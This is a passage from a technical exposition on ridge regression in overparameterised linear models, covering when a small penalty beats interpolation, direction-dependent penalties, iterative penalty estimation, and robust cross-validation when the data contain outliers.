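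*Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* derives an exact condition for when adding a small penalty to the exact fit increases the error, in a case where p = 2n and half of the directions are strong and half are weak. If the strong directions have four times the variance of the weak ones and carry all of the signal, a small penalty increases the error when the SNR is at least 27. If the coefficients are equally large in both groups, a small penalty reduces the error at any SNR.

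Even when zero is the best ridge penalty, the exact fit is not the best possible estimator. It is the best only among fits that penalise all directions equally. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) shows that an analyst who knew how the signal is distributed over the directions would use a different penalty for each, and that the resulting fit would not interpolate. The paper describes the best direction-dependent penalty but leaves estimating it from training data alone to future work.

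### Choosing the penalty from contaminated data

The best penalty depends on σ², ‖β‖² and the direction of β, none of which the analyst knows. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, propose estimating them. They show that at the best penalty for predicting at the training points,

t = σ² · Σwᵢ/Σwᵢθᵢ², with wᵢ = kᵢ²/(kᵢ + t)³,

where θᵢ is the true coefficient along direction i. Starting from a guess, they apply the formula repeatedly until t stops changing, and they prove that this converges if the noise is small enough. A preliminary ridge fit supplies the θᵢ. When p ≥ n, an unpenalised fit has no residuals from which to estimate σ², so they use two-fold cross-validation, which fits each half of the data and tests on the other. In their experiments on synthetic clean data, the resulting penalty was close to the best for new points too.

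This method's penalty would not adjust for the outliers in the running example. If the preliminary fit at p = 5,000 is close to the minimum-norm interpolator, outliers raise the estimated noise variance and the estimated squared coefficients in the same proportion, so their ratio, and hence the penalty, stays at about p/2 = 2,500. On the contaminated data, this penalty gives an error of about 24, which is better than the exact fit's 29.9 but worse than predicting zero.

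Testing candidate penalties on held-out data avoids these estimates, but outliers in that data can reverse the ranking of the penalties. The same can happen when the analyst tunes a robust loss. With five outliers among 50 held-out points, the exact fit would score better than near-total shrinkage more than a third of the time, compared with about 3% of the time without the outliers.

*Robust Regression with Compositional Covariates* (2019) describes a cross-validation procedure that discards held-out points whose errors are too large relative to a robust estimate of the residual scale, computed from the training part. The procedure then chooses the penalty using the standard deviation of the remaining residuals, averaged over ten folds.

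Vilucchio and colleagues found a bias towards short coefficients, which this procedure corrects only if the outliers are large enough to recognise. Their model also allows outliers that keep part of their signal. If 30% of the points are outliers that keep half their signal, the bias is 15%.

The result also depends on whether the analyst deletes the outliers from the training data before fitting. If the analyst cleans only the held-out data, the best penalty is still 251,000, which removes nearly all of the signal from the fit. If the analyst deletes the training outliers first, the best penalty falls back to 1,000, and the exact fit to the remaining points is again almost as good as the best ridge fit.
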